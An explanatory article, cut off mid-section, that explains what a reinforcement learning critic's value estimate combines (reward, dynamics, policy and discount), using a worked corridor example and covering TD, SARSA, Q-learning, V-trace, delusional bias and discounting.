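# What a learned value estimate mixes together: reward, dynamics, policy and discount

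## What is a critic, and what goes into the number it outputs?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Designers try to choose the reward so that an agent that collects a lot of it does what they want. Reinforcement learning programs have beaten the best human players at Go, played Atari games from raw pixels and steered simulated robots, and developers now also use the method to train language models.

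A critic is the part of a reinforcement learning agent, now usually a neural network, that takes in a situation and outputs one number, an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Many systems learn a critic alongside the behaviour itself because rewards tend to come late. A Go program may receive 1 for a win and nothing for the hundred-odd moves that led there, so the reward for a single move is almost useless for judging whether the move was good.

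The number a critic should output depends on what rewards the environment gives, how the environment responds to actions, how the agent will behave, and how much less a late reward counts than an early one. These four factors have standard names and symbols, and a little algebra shows how they combine.

### States, rewards, policies and returns

A state is a situation the agent can be in, as the learning problem describes it. OpenAI's primer *Part 1* defines a state as a complete description of the world, whereas an observation, such as a single camera image, may leave things out. In practice, agents often see only observations, and papers tend to write s for both. The dynamics P(s′|s,a) give the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function r(s,a) gives the agent a number for each step, which can also depend on the state where the step ends. The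 policy π(a|s) is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses its actions. States, actions, dynamics and rewards together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

An agent starts at square S in a corridor and walks to a middle square M, receiving no reward for the step. At M it can quit, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish), or it can go on. If it goes on, it reaches a prize with reward R with probability p. Otherwise it finds nothing, and the episode ends either way. The agent goes on with probability q and quits with probability 1 − q. R belongs to the reward function, p to the dynamics and q to the policy.

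The fourth ingredient is the discount factor, gamma or γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The return is the sum of discounted rewards from a given moment on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If γ is 0.9, an agent that starts at S and reaches a prize of 10 has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The return of the same run from M is 10. OpenAI's primer gives an everyday reason for discounting, that cash now is better than cash later, and a mathematical one, that an endless sum of rewards may grow without limit. Discounting keeps the sum finite. For example, if each reward is at most 1 and γ is 0.9, no return can exceed 10.

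A value function V assigns to each state its expected return under a stated policy. "Expected" has its statistical meaning, the average over everything random, and in the corridor there are two sources of randomness, the agent's own choice at M and the luck of the path beyond it. From M the agent has a chance of q × p of collecting R, so V(M) = qpR. From S the same prize lies one step further off, and

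V(S) = γqpR.

The action-value function Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the stated policy. At M, going on has Q = pR and quitting has Q = 0. V(M) is the average of these two values, weighted by the policy's probability of each action. The advantage, Q − V, is how much better an action is than the policy's average. If the prize is R = 10, going on always reaches it (p = 1), and the agent goes on with probability q = 0.8, then V(M) is 8, the advantage of going on is +2, and the advantage of quitting is −8. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the advantages sum to zero (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0). This holds in every state of any problem, because V is the average of Q under the same probabilities.

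These quantities all refer to the policy the agent follows and are usually called on-policy values. The optimal value of a state is the highest value that any policy could achieve from that state.

Value and reward are easy to mix up. Square S gives no reward, but its value may still be 7 or 700. A state can also give a high reward and have a low value if the step out of it leads somewhere bad. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook (Bista, 2026), puts confusing the two first in a list of practical pitfalls.

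### The Bellman equation

Adding up whole futures is laborious, and there is a shortcut. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, since every later reward carries at least one factor of γ, which one can take outside the sum:

G₀ = r₀ + γG₁.

Now average both sides over everything that may happen. The left side becomes V(s). On the right, the agent picks action a with probability π(a|s), collects r(s,a) on average, and lands in s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). What remains is the average of G₁ given that the agent is in s′. By the Markov condition the road to s′ makes no difference to what follows, and so this average is simply V(s′). The result is the Bellman equation:

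V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

One Σ sums over all actions and the other over all next states. In slides for a University of Washington course, Jamieson proves the equation the same way, by unrolling the sum one step. For the corridor, the equation gives V(M) = q × pR + (1 − q) × 0 = qpR and V(S) = 0 + γV(M), as before.

That equation combines the policy π, the reward function r, the discount γ and the dynamics P into a single number.

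### All states at once

A problem with a hundred states has a hundred Bellman equations, and each contains the values of other states. They are all linear in those values, so one matrix equation can hold them. Let V be the column of all state values. Let r_π be the column whose entry for s is the average reward of one step from s when the agent follows π. Let P_π be the square table whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that one step from s, again under π, ends in s′. Then

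V = r_π + γP_π V, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1, and the exponent −1 marks the inverse, the counterpart of division.

The matrix I − γP_π always has an inverse when γ is below 1. Jamieson proves this for the matching formula for Q, and the same argument works here. Take any non-zero column x, and let m be the largest absolute value among its entries. Each row of P_π holds probabilities, so each entry of P_π x is an average of the entries of x and has absolute value at most m. Subtracting γP_π x from x therefore leaves at least one entry of absolute value (1 − γ)m or more, which is above zero. So I − γP_π never turns a non-zero column into zero, and any square matrix with that property has an inverse.

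What the inverse contains becomes plainer when one expands it as a series, as in *Successor Representation Active Inference* (2022):

(I − γP_π)⁻¹ = I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …

The term I represents the agent's current state. The term γP_π gives the probabilities of where it will be one step later, discounted once, and γ²P_π² gives those for two steps later, discounted twice. In the sum of all these terms, the entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s. Dayan introduced this matrix in 1993 as the successor representation. The value of s is the sum, over all states s′, of the expected discounted number of visits to s′ times the expected reward per visit.

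Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) write in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* that this form "cleanly factorises" value into transition information and reward information. They point out that once a system has learned the table of visits for a policy, it can compute that policy's value under a new reward function without further learning.

The factorisation separates visits from rewards cleanly, but it separates the four ingredients less cleanly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) loosely describes the visit table as the environment's dynamics, although P_π averages over the agent's choices and the discount runs through every term. The policy also affects r_π whenever rewards depend on actions. In the corridor, with S and M as the only states, the inverse has the rows (1, γ) and (0, 1), and r_π is the column (0, qpR). The "reward" factor therefore includes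 the prize, the path and the agent's hesitation, while the "dynamics" factor contains only the walk from S to M and the discount.

Where p and q appear depends on how the reward is assigned. Suppose the prize sits on its own square, and the agent collects it for being on that square instead of for the step that leads there. The row of S in the visit table is then (1, γ, γ²qp) and the reward column is (0, 0, R), so p and q are now in the visit table instead of the reward column. V(S) also gains an extra factor of γ, because the reward arrives one step later. Wiltzer and colleagues assume this kind of state-based reward, which is why their split is so tidy.

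### Four corridors with the same value

The corridor's value at S is the product of four numbers, R, p, q and γ, so very different corridors can have the same value.

| Setting | Prize R | Path succeeds, p | Agent goes on, q | Discount γ | V(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prize | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Unreliable path | 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Hesitant agent | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
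| Steep discount | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 7.2 |

The small-prize setting and the unreliable path differ in what the world contains. The agent always gets 8 in the first, while in the second it gets 10 four times in five and otherwise nothing. The hesitant agent's world is as generous as any in the table, but the agent gives up a fifth of the time, and the value doesn't show why. The agent with the steep discount always walks on and always collects 10. Its value is low only because a designer chose to discount a one-step delay by 28 percent instead of 10 percent.

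A perfectly trained critic would output 7.2 at S in all four corridors. Other combinations also give 7.2, such as a prize of 1,000 at the end of a path that succeeds eight times in a thousand, with q at 1 and γ at 0.9. Any three of the numbers can vary within wide limits as long as the fourth is adjusted to match. Further training would not make the critic's output differ between corridors, because that output is already exactly right. To tell which corridor the agent is in, an observer needs some other observation, such as the value at M or a record of what the agent does there.

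Unlike this small example, a real critic faces millions of states, and each of its values is a sum of many such products. The factors are at least as hard to recover from a sum as from a single product, because one output gives only one equation for all the unknowns.

### How a critic learns its number

The matrix formula requires the full tables of dynamics and rewards, which an agent that learns by trial and error doesn't have. It has a record of each state it was in, the action it took there, the reward it received, and the state that followed. Two families of methods estimate values from such records, and Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both.

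Monte Carlo methods wait until the episode is over, compute the actual return G from each state the agent visited, and move the estimate some way towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ G − V(s) ]

The learning rate η, a small positive number, determines how far each update moves the estimate toward the observed return. Over many episodes the estimate settles near the average return, which is the definition of a value. The drawback is that returns are noisy, because each one depends on every chance event up to the end of the episode.

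Temporal-difference methods, TD for short, take the Bellman equation as their recipe. After a single step from s to s′ with reward r, they move V(s) towards r + γV(s′):

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The quantity in brackets is the TD error. Part of the target is itself an estimate, and training one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping.

The corridor with the unreliable path shows the difference. Suppose all estimates start at 0, η is 0.5, and the first two runs reach the prize. Monte Carlo compares V(S) with a return of 9 each time, raising it to 4.5 and then to 6.75. TD leaves V(S) at 0 on the first run, because V(M) is still 0 when the agent reaches M, and raises V(M) to 5. On the second run it raises V(S) to 2.25 and V(M) to 7.5. Under TD, the prize's effect on the estimates moves back one square per run. If the third run fails, Monte Carlo halves V(S) to 3.375. TD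 raises V(S) to 4.5, because its target is 0.9 times the V(M) of 7.5 from the earlier runs. The failure lowers only V(M) at first. With many more runs and a suitably shrinking learning rate, both methods' estimates of V(S) converge to 7.2.

TD gains from this indirectness when many routes pass through the same state. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (Greydanus and Olah, 2019) explains this in terms of crossing paths. Monte Carlo averages over the runs the agent actually made, while TD in effect averages over every path that could be spliced together from them. If the corridor had a second entrance, runs from that entrance would improve V(M), and through it the estimate for S, even though none of them had visited S.

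Some targets fall between TD and Monte Carlo. An n-step target adds up n real rewards and then bootstraps. The lambda return is a weighted average of all the n-step targets, with a parameter λ that gives pure TD at 0 and pure Monte Carlo at 1.

When the critic is a neural network, there is no table of values to edit. The error in brackets instead adjusts the network's weights w, each in proportion to its influence on the output for s:

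w ← w + η [ target − V_w(s) ] ∇V_w(s)

The last factor, the gradient, is the list of those influences. Adjusting the weights for one state also changes the output for other states, which is how a network can give a value for a state it has not encountered before. For the same reason, the estimates are no longer guaranteed to converge to the true values, and learned critics do go wrong in characteristic ways.

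The procedure never represents p, q or R separately. The records contain both rewards and transitions, but the target combines them before it is used to train the critic. Only γ appears explicitly, because the designer put it there. *Disentangling Dynamics and Returns* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2019) criticises ordinary value learning on these grounds, arguing that Monte Carlo and TD both estimate value without handling the entanglement of rewards and dynamics. It proposes a two-stage critic in which one network predicts a summary of the future trajectory without reference to reward, and another maps any such summary to its return. The composite equals Q exactly when the mapping from summary to return is linear, and gives a lower bound on Q when the mapping is merely convex (curved upwards). The first stage still depends on the policy, so it mixes the agent's behaviour with the environment's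 dynamics. Even this partial separation had to be built into the architecture, with each stage trained on its own target.

### What the critic is for

Some methods choose actions directly from the value estimates. In Q-learning, the agent takes the action with the highest Q, except for occasional random actions to explore, so it needs no separate policy. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) and a critic together. The actor alone chooses the actions, and the critic evaluates them during training.

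An actor can learn without a critic's grades by making each action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it, but it learns slowly. If every return in some state lies between 90 and 110, every action taken there becomes more probable, including the bad ones, and the difference between good and bad actions emerges only gradually from the noise. If the critic's V for that state is 100, subtracting it turns a return of 110 into +10 and a return of 90 into −10, so the actor makes the better action more probable and the worse one less probable. Greydanus and Olah note that estimating value is the whole problem in many approaches, whereas actor-critic methods use it to reduce noise.

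Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a widely used example, and Murphy gives its steps. The current policy acts while the system records states, actions and rewards. The critic then outputs a value for each recorded state. From these values and the rewards, the system computes a target for the critic at each step and an estimate of the advantage of the action taken, which is a discounted sum of TD errors from that step on. Several rounds of weight updates follow on the same batch. Each update moves the critic's outputs towards their targets, raises the probability of actions with positive advantage, lowers it for those with negative advantage, and includes a bonus for keeping the policy random. To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one and gives no extra credit for moving their ratio outside a narrow band around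 1.

In the corridor with the hesitant agent, an accurate critic has V(M) = 8. A run in which the agent goes on brings 10 and gives that action an advantage of 2, while a run in which it quits gives quitting an advantage of −8. Both results push q upwards. If the band allows a change of 20 percent, going on earns no further credit once q reaches 0.96, though the next batch can raise q further. The prize, the path and the discount are unchanged, but the true value of S has risen from 7.2 to 8.64 and will approach 9 as q approaches 1. The critic's advantages changed the policy, so its old estimate for S is now wrong and it has to learn that value again for the new policy.

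## Whose behaviour does a value estimate assume?

In the third corridor setting, the path is certain and the prize is 10. The hesitant agent goes on from M four times in five, so the on-policy value of M is 8. The optimal value is 10, which assumes the agent always goes on. The two values differ whenever the agent's policy is worse than the best one. A critic can also learn a number that matches neither, such as the value of an earlier version of the agent or of a blend of several versions. Some critics output numbers that are not the value of any policy.

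### SARSA and Q-learning

Two classic training rules for Q differ only in how they fill in what happens after the next state. SARSA takes its name from the records it uses (state, action, reward, state, action), and its target contains the next action a′ that the agent really took:

r + γQ(s′,a′)

Q-learning ignores that action and uses the best one available in s′:

r + γ max_b Q(s′,b)

In the corridor, both rules learn that going on at M is worth 10 and quitting is worth 0, because both actions end the episode. Their estimates differ for walking from S to M. SARSA's target is 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the runs where the agent then goes on and 0 in the runs where it quits, so its estimate settles at the average, 7.2. Q-learning's target is 9 in every run, including those where the agent quits. The two estimates end up 1.8 apart even though they are learned from the same runs, and more training won't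 close the gap.

A variant called Expected SARSA replaces the action taken with an average over the policy's probabilities, so its target is 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2 every time. The designer can put any policy into that average, including one that the agent doesn't follow. If it is the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q, the average becomes a maximum and the rule becomes Q-learning. The agent's own behaviour then decides only which states and actions the critic gets to learn about. As long as the agent keeps trying all of them, a Q-learning critic that stores its values in a table converges to the optimal values. (Taking a maximum over noisy estimates also pushes them upwards, which is a separate error.)

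Cliff walking, a standard textbook example, shows how much the behaviour a value estimate assumes can change which route looks good. The agent starts at one end of the bottom row of a grid and must reach a goal at the other end. The squares between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Rewards are not discounted. To explore, the agent picks a random direction one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q.

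The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff. On each square there, the agent has a 2.5 percent chance of stepping off (one random step in ten, one direction in four), which lowers the expected return by 2.5 points beyond the ordinary step penalty. Over ten such squares the expected loss is roughly 25 points, whereas a route one row higher takes only two extra steps. SARSA's targets include the falls, so the values along the edge drop and the agent learns a safer route further up. In Q-learning, a fall lowers only the Q of the downward action, which the maximum never selects, so the edge squares keep the values they would have for an agent that never slips.

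The Q-learning agent therefore walks along the edge, sometimes falls off, and collects less reward during training than the SARSA agent, although it learns the values of the better policy. If the designer gradually reduces exploration to zero, both methods converge to the edge route. SARSA's low values for the edge were correct for an agent that sometimes steps off it while exploring, but they would mislead anyone who assumed they applied to the squares under any policy.

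### Critics that learn from older behaviour

PPO, the actor-critic method from the previous section, trains its critic to estimate the on-policy value. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes fitting the critic to each batch of experience while updating the policy on the same data. The critic therefore lags behind the policy, as the old estimate for S did in the corridor, and the lag disappears only when the policy stops changing.

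Some algorithms deliberately let the value estimate lag behind the policy. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) updates the policy with the critic from before the latest refit, because refitting the critic first would add bias. A critic that has just been refit to a batch has partly fit the noise in that batch's returns. If it fit every return exactly, every advantage would be zero. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) also clips the critic's updates so that new values stay close to the previous ones. If a clip let the estimate for M move by at most 1 per batch, a rise in q from 0.8 to 0.96 would raise the true value from 8 to 9.6 but the estimate only from 8 to 9.

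Other methods train on samples from a replay buffer, which stores past transitions from many earlier versions of the policy. Experience is often hard to collect, and the buffer lets the system use each transition many times. Suppose the agent used to go on at M half the time and now does so 80 percent of the time, but the buffer holds only the older runs. The value of S was 4.5 under the old policy and is 7.2 under the current one. Which value the critic learns depends on how far its target follows the stored runs.

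Old runs do no harm with a one-step target, because the stored step from S to M records only the reward of 0 and the arrival at M, not what the agent did next. Training averages over the possible next actions using the current policy's probabilities, which gives 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for controlling simulated robots, works this way. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) classifies SAC as off-policy, meaning able to learn about one policy from another's data, because the current policy enters the target only at the next state.

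A two-step target also includes the stored reward for what the agent did at M. That reward was 10 in half of the runs, so the estimate settles at 4.5, the old policy's value. If half the buffer came from the old policy and half from the current one, the estimate would be 5.85, the value for an agent that goes on 65 percent of the time, which no version of this agent ever did. *Revisiting Critic Estimation* deliberately trains multi-step critics on replayed data without a correction, as several earlier methods did. It describes the result as "an off-policy estimate of an on-policy target", with a bias that depends on the age of the data, and treats the practical harm as a question for experiments.

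*Policy as Data* (2026) points out that SAC and two related methods, DDPG and TD3, train the critic on the old data so that the actor's own update can stay on-policy. They also use target networks, slowly changing copies of the critic that supply the bootstrapped part of the target, which reintroduces some lag. *Policy as Data* proposes storing the critic's advantage estimates in the buffer next to the actions. These go out of date too, because an advantage compares an action with the policy's average. For example, going on at M had an advantage of 5 when the agent went on half the time, but it has an advantage of 2 now. The paper's error analysis has separate terms for drift from stale data and for bias in the stored estimates.

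Even a one-step target can't supply experience that the buffer lacks. If the old policy had never gone on from M, no stored transition would contain the prize, so the critic's output for going on would be a guess, and training would pass that guess back to S. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) separates two parts of the error in a critic that evaluates a fixed policy from a buffer. One part comes from finite data and shrinks when sampling draws on both older and newer experience. The other depends on how well the samples cover what the evaluated policy needs, and a different way of sampling is better for reducing it.

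### V-trace and the policy in between

Multi-step targets can use old data from a behaviour policy μ to evaluate a target policy π if they reweight the data. The ratio π(a|s)/μ(a|s) is the probability that the target policy takes action a in state s, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy does. Weighting each recorded step by its ratio makes the old data match, on average, data from the target policy. However, the ratios multiply over several steps, and their product can vary widely from run to run.

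Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, limit this with a correction called V-trace. In their system many copies of the agent gather experience and send it to a central learner, whose policy may be several updates ahead by the time the data arrive. V-trace caps the ratios. For a run that starts in state s₀, the critic's target is

V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ (c₀ c₁ … cₜ₋₁) ρₜ [ rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ]

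The bracket is the TD error at step t. Its weight ρₜ is the ratio at that step, capped at ρ̄, and each c is a ratio capped at c̄. If the two policies are the same and c̄ is at least 1, all the weights are 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary n-step target.

The two caps have different effects. Espeholt and colleagues prove that c̄ changes only how fast the estimates converge, while ρ̄ changes what they converge to. When a table holds the values, the estimates settle on the value function of a policy proportional to

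min( ρ̄ μ(a|s), π(a|s) ).

With no cap, the policy being evaluated is the target policy. As the cap approaches zero, it becomes the behaviour policy, and for caps in between, it lies between the two.

In the corridor, μ goes on 50 percent of the time and π 80 percent of the time, so the ratio π/μ is 1.6 for going on and 0.4 for quitting. With a cap of 1, the weights are 1 and 0.4, and the estimate for M stops changing when 0.5 × 1 × (10 − V) + 0.5 × 0.4 × (0 − V) = 0, which gives V = 7.14.

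| Cap ρ̄ | Chance of going on in the policy whose value the critic learns | V(M) | V(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | 50% (behaviour policy) | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 64% | 6.36 | 5.73 |
| 1 | 71% | 7.14 | 6.43 |
| 1.6 or more | 80% (target policy) | 8 | 7.2 |

A critic with a cap of 1 would output 6.43 for S however long it trained on these data, and that is the value of a policy that appears only in the formula. The corridor exaggerates the effect, because a lag of a few updates usually leaves π and μ much closer together than 80 and 50 percent. Espeholt and colleagues accept the bias because they assume it stays small when the cap is large enough.

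### Values that no available policy can achieve

The critics above each learn the value of some policy, real or hypothetical. Q-learning may not when it replaces the table with a function that has few adjustable weights. The agent takes whichever action has the highest Q, so its policy comes from its values, and such a function can produce only some combinations of choices. An update may still rely on a combination of actions that no policy available to the function would take. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, called the resulting error delusional bias.

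Their example has four states in a row. Moving forward leads to the next state, and moving forward from the last one ends the episode with a reward of 2. Stopping ends the episode with nothing, except in s₁, where it pays 0.3 and has a one in ten chance of carrying the agent to s₄ instead of ending the episode. There is no discounting. Always moving forward is best and has a value of 2. The critic has only two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and computes its values like this:

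| State | Q of moving forward | Q of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.8θ₁ | θ₂ |
| s₂ | 0.8θ₁ | 0 |
| s₃ | −θ₁ | 0 |
| s₄ | −θ₁ | θ₂ |

The agent moves forward from s₂ only if θ₁ is positive, and from s₃ only if θ₁ is negative, so it can't move forward from both. The best available policy stops at s₁ and moves forward if it lands in s₄. This policy has a value of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, and weights of −2 and 0.5 produce it.

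Q-learning doesn't find them. When the agent explores with half of its actions, the weights settle near −0.235 and 0.279. The critic's estimates in s₄ are then 0.235 for moving forward and 0.279 for stopping, so the agent stops and misses the reward of 2, and its policy is worth 0.3.

The update for moving forward from s₂ causes the problem. Its target is the highest Q in s₃, and when θ₁ is negative that is the value of moving forward again. Raising the estimate for s₂ towards this target means raising θ₁, which lowers the value in s₃ on which the target is based. Meanwhile, experience in s₄ pulls θ₁ down towards −2. These opposing updates settle at a compromise where the critic's value for moving forward from s₂ is 0.8 × (−0.235) = −0.188. No policy has that value, because the problem contains no negative rewards.

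When Lu and colleagues left out the inconsistent updates, Q-learning converged to the best available policy, so the limited function alone did not cause the failure. The order of the data also matters. A critic trained on batches from s₄, then s₃, s₂ and s₁ gives moving forward from s₁ the value of the always-forward policy, which the agent can't follow. The same conflict can arise for any function of fixed capacity, including a neural network, because there will always be some combination of choices that it can't represent.

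Their remedy keeps several candidate values for each action, records the choices each one depends on, and discards candidates whose choices conflict. They tested it on two small grids with randomly chosen features. Conventional methods produced policies worth nothing in 9 of 10 trials on one grid and in all 10 on the other, while the consistent method came close to the best possible value. Tracking these choices takes too much computation for large problems, so *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a penalty that applies whenever another action's value exceeds that of the action an earlier target relied on. The penalty improved Q-learning on various Atari games, in some cases dramatically. Su and colleagues conclude that delusion does occur in practice, but the evidence is indirect, since a penalty that steadies the agent's choices might also help for other reasons.

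### Which sets of values belong to a policy?

One can picture all the achievable values at once by treating the value of each state as a coordinate, so that every policy becomes a point. With the path certain, the corridor has the points V(S) = 9q and V(M) = 10q for q from 0 to 1. They form a straight line from (0, 0) to (9, 10). The same holds in general: if one varies a policy in a single state and fixes it everywhere else, the value functions lie on a line segment. Varying it in all states fills out a shape with flat sides, the value function polytope. (A polytope is the counterpart of a polygon in any number of dimensions.)

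A critic's outputs also form a point, but training can move that point outside the polytope. In the previous section's TD example, two successful runs left V(S) at 2.25 and V(M) at 7.5, although every policy in the corridor has V(S) equal to 0.9 times V(M). Chan, De Asis and Sutton (2020), in *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making*, plotted Q-learning's estimates over 500 steps in a two-state problem where the agent can stay or switch. The estimates left the polytope more when the agent explored at a low fixed rate than when it started with a high exploration rate and reduced it.

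Policy evaluation starts from a policy and finds its values. Chan and colleagues reverse the direction and call the result inverse policy evaluation: given the values, the reward function, the dynamics and the discount, find a policy that fits. For state values, the Bellman equation provides a test that works one state at a time. For each action in a state s, compute the backup

b(a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

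A policy's value in s is the average of these backups, weighted by its action probabilities, so no policy has the given values if V(s) lies outside the range of the backups in even one state. If V(s) lies within that range in every state, one can choose action probabilities in each state that make the average equal V(s). The given values then satisfy the Bellman equation for that policy, and because the equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, they are its values.

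At M, the backup is 10 for going on and 0 for quitting, so a value of 8 is consistent with only one policy, the one that goes on with probability q = 0.8. No policy gives M a value of 12. V(M) = 8 is also inconsistent with V(S) = 9, because the only backup at S is then 7.2.

With more than two actions, the value usually no longer determines the policy. Suppose M also has a detour that gives a certain reward of 4. An agent that goes on 80 percent of the time and otherwise quits has a value of 8 there, but so does an agent that goes on two thirds of the time and otherwise takes the detour, and so does any blend of the two policies. An observer who knows the values, rewards and dynamics perfectly still couldn't tell whether this agent ever quits. The value determines the policy in a state only if a single set of probabilities gives the right average, as with two actions whose backups differ,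 or when the value equals the backup of a single best action.

An action value depends on the policy only through the choices that follow the action. Q at M is 10 for going on and 0 for quitting, however likely the agent is to do either, so the probability q of going on at M affects only Q at S. If a second state also led to M in one step, the critic's values for the two states would have to imply the same q. Values of 7.2 and 9 would be inconsistent, because the first requires q to be 0.8 and the second requires it to be 1.

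When a critic's values fit no policy, Chan and colleagues choose the policy whose Bellman equation the values come closest to satisfying. They also bound the difference between that policy's true values and the true values of the policy the critic was meant to evaluate. With a discount factor of 0.9, the difference is at most 19 times the critic's largest error plus 10 times the largest remaining mismatch in the Bellman equation, so the bound is useful only when both are small.

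Inverse policy evaluation recovers the policy that the values fit, which can differ from the policy that produced the data. For the trained Q-learning critic in the cliff example, it returns a policy that never steps off the edge, although the agent regularly fell off while training the critic.

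## What does the discount factor do to a value estimate?

Inverse policy evaluation needs the discount factor, γ, as an input. The designer sets γ before training, often to 0.99, and the choice affects every value the critic learns. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 10 when γ is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). The world and the agent's behaviour are the same in all three cases.

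### Delay, survival and horizon

In the simplest interpretation, γ sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 4 now and a reward of 5 three steps later. At a γ of 0.9, the later reward is worth 5 × 0.9³ = 3.65, so the agent does better to take the 4. At 0.95, it is worth 4.29, so the agent does better to wait. The preference changes at a γ of about 0.928, where 5γ³ equals 4. Two agents with the same reward function in the same world can therefore make opposite choices because of γ alone.

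Discounting by γ gives the same value estimate as not discounting but having the episode end with probability 1 − γ after every step. The agent then survives t steps with probability γᵗ, so a reward t steps away has the same expected value in both cases. At a 10 percent risk per step, the agent that waits for the 5 gets it 72.9 percent of the time, so its expected reward is again about 3.65. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) states this as an equality that holds for every policy, state and action. A perfect critic therefore gives the same outputs for an agent that discounts in a world without this risk as for an agent that doesn't discount in a world with it. An observer needs a record of how often episodes actually end to tell the two cases apart.

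Under the survival reading, γ also determines how long an agent can expect to last. An agent with a 10 percent risk of ending at each step lasts 10 steps on average, counting the present one. In general this average is 1/(1 − γ), the usual measure of an agent's effective horizon. When rewards arrive at a constant rate, a little under two thirds of the value comes from within the horizon and the rest from beyond it. Rewards far beyond the horizon add almost nothing. A reward of 1,000 that is 200 steps away adds 134 to the value when γ is 0.99 and the horizon is 100 steps, but less than a millionth when γ is 0.9 and the horizon is 10 steps.

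γ sets a horizon in steps, so the horizon in real time depends on how long each step lasts. Atari agents commonly repeat each action for four frames, so a horizon of 100 steps covers 400 frames. If the designer halves the length of a step and leaves γ unchanged, the horizon in real time also halves.

### The discount in training and the discount in the score

Researchers seldom judge an agent by its training objective. On Atari games, they train with a γ below 1 and then report the undiscounted score per episode. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that the optimal policy depends on γ, so agents trained with different discounts share no objective by which to rank them. He asks researchers to report the training and evaluation discounts separately. In the choice between 4 and 5, waiting for the 5 gives the higher undiscounted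 score. An agent trained with γ = 0.9 takes the 4 and scores one point less, although its critic's estimate of 3.65 for waiting is correct for its training objective.

Training with a γ of 1 would remove the mismatch, but it tends to make learning harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a case study in which an agent tunes a genetic algorithm, found that larger discount factors helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable.

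A low discount can even give better estimates of a value that the designer defines with a high one. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why. A regulariser is a constraint on training that keeps a model from fitting noise in its data. Write γₑ for the discount by which the designer judges the estimate and γ for the lower one used in training. The TD error at γ can then be rearranged as

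r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) [ (γₑ/γ) r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ) V(s) ].

The bracket contains a TD error at the higher discount, with rewards scaled up by γₑ/γ, and an extra term that pulls V(s) towards zero. A penalty on the square of the critic's output would produce the same term. In the corridor with a guaranteed prize of 10, an agent that always goes on, γ = 0.9 and γₑ = 0.99, the scaled prize is 11 and the pull is 0.1V. The estimate for M therefore settles where 11 − V − 0.1V = 0, at 10, and the estimate for S settles where 0.99 × 10 − V − 0.1V = 0, at 9. Both are the ordinary values at γ = 0.9.

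Amit and colleagues prove that, with a matching change to the learning rate, the two procedures produce the same weights after every update. So nobody could tell from the finished network whether it was trained with a discount of 0.9, or with a discount of 0.99, larger rewards and a penalty.

Their experiments show when the penalty helps. In small grid problems with randomly drawn rewards and transitions, critics estimated the values of a random policy from a limited number of recorded runs. Across 1,000 such problems, training at a lower discount gave estimates closer to the true values at 0.99 when data were scarce. A conventional penalty on large weights helped about as much. Lower discounts helped most when the data covered the states evenly, which fits the algebra, since the penalty affects only states that appear in the data. On simulated robots, discounts around 0.99 worked best with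 200,000 steps of experience, and lower ones generally worked best with less, although the tasks differed widely. A γ of 0.95 in a published system may therefore reflect a shortage of data rather than how much the designer cares about the distant future.

### Time limits that count as endings

Simulations usually cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps, 1,000 in the standard robot tasks, even though nothing happens to the robot at that moment. If a training program treats the cut-off as a real ending, it leaves out the bootstrapped part of the target, as if no reward could follow.

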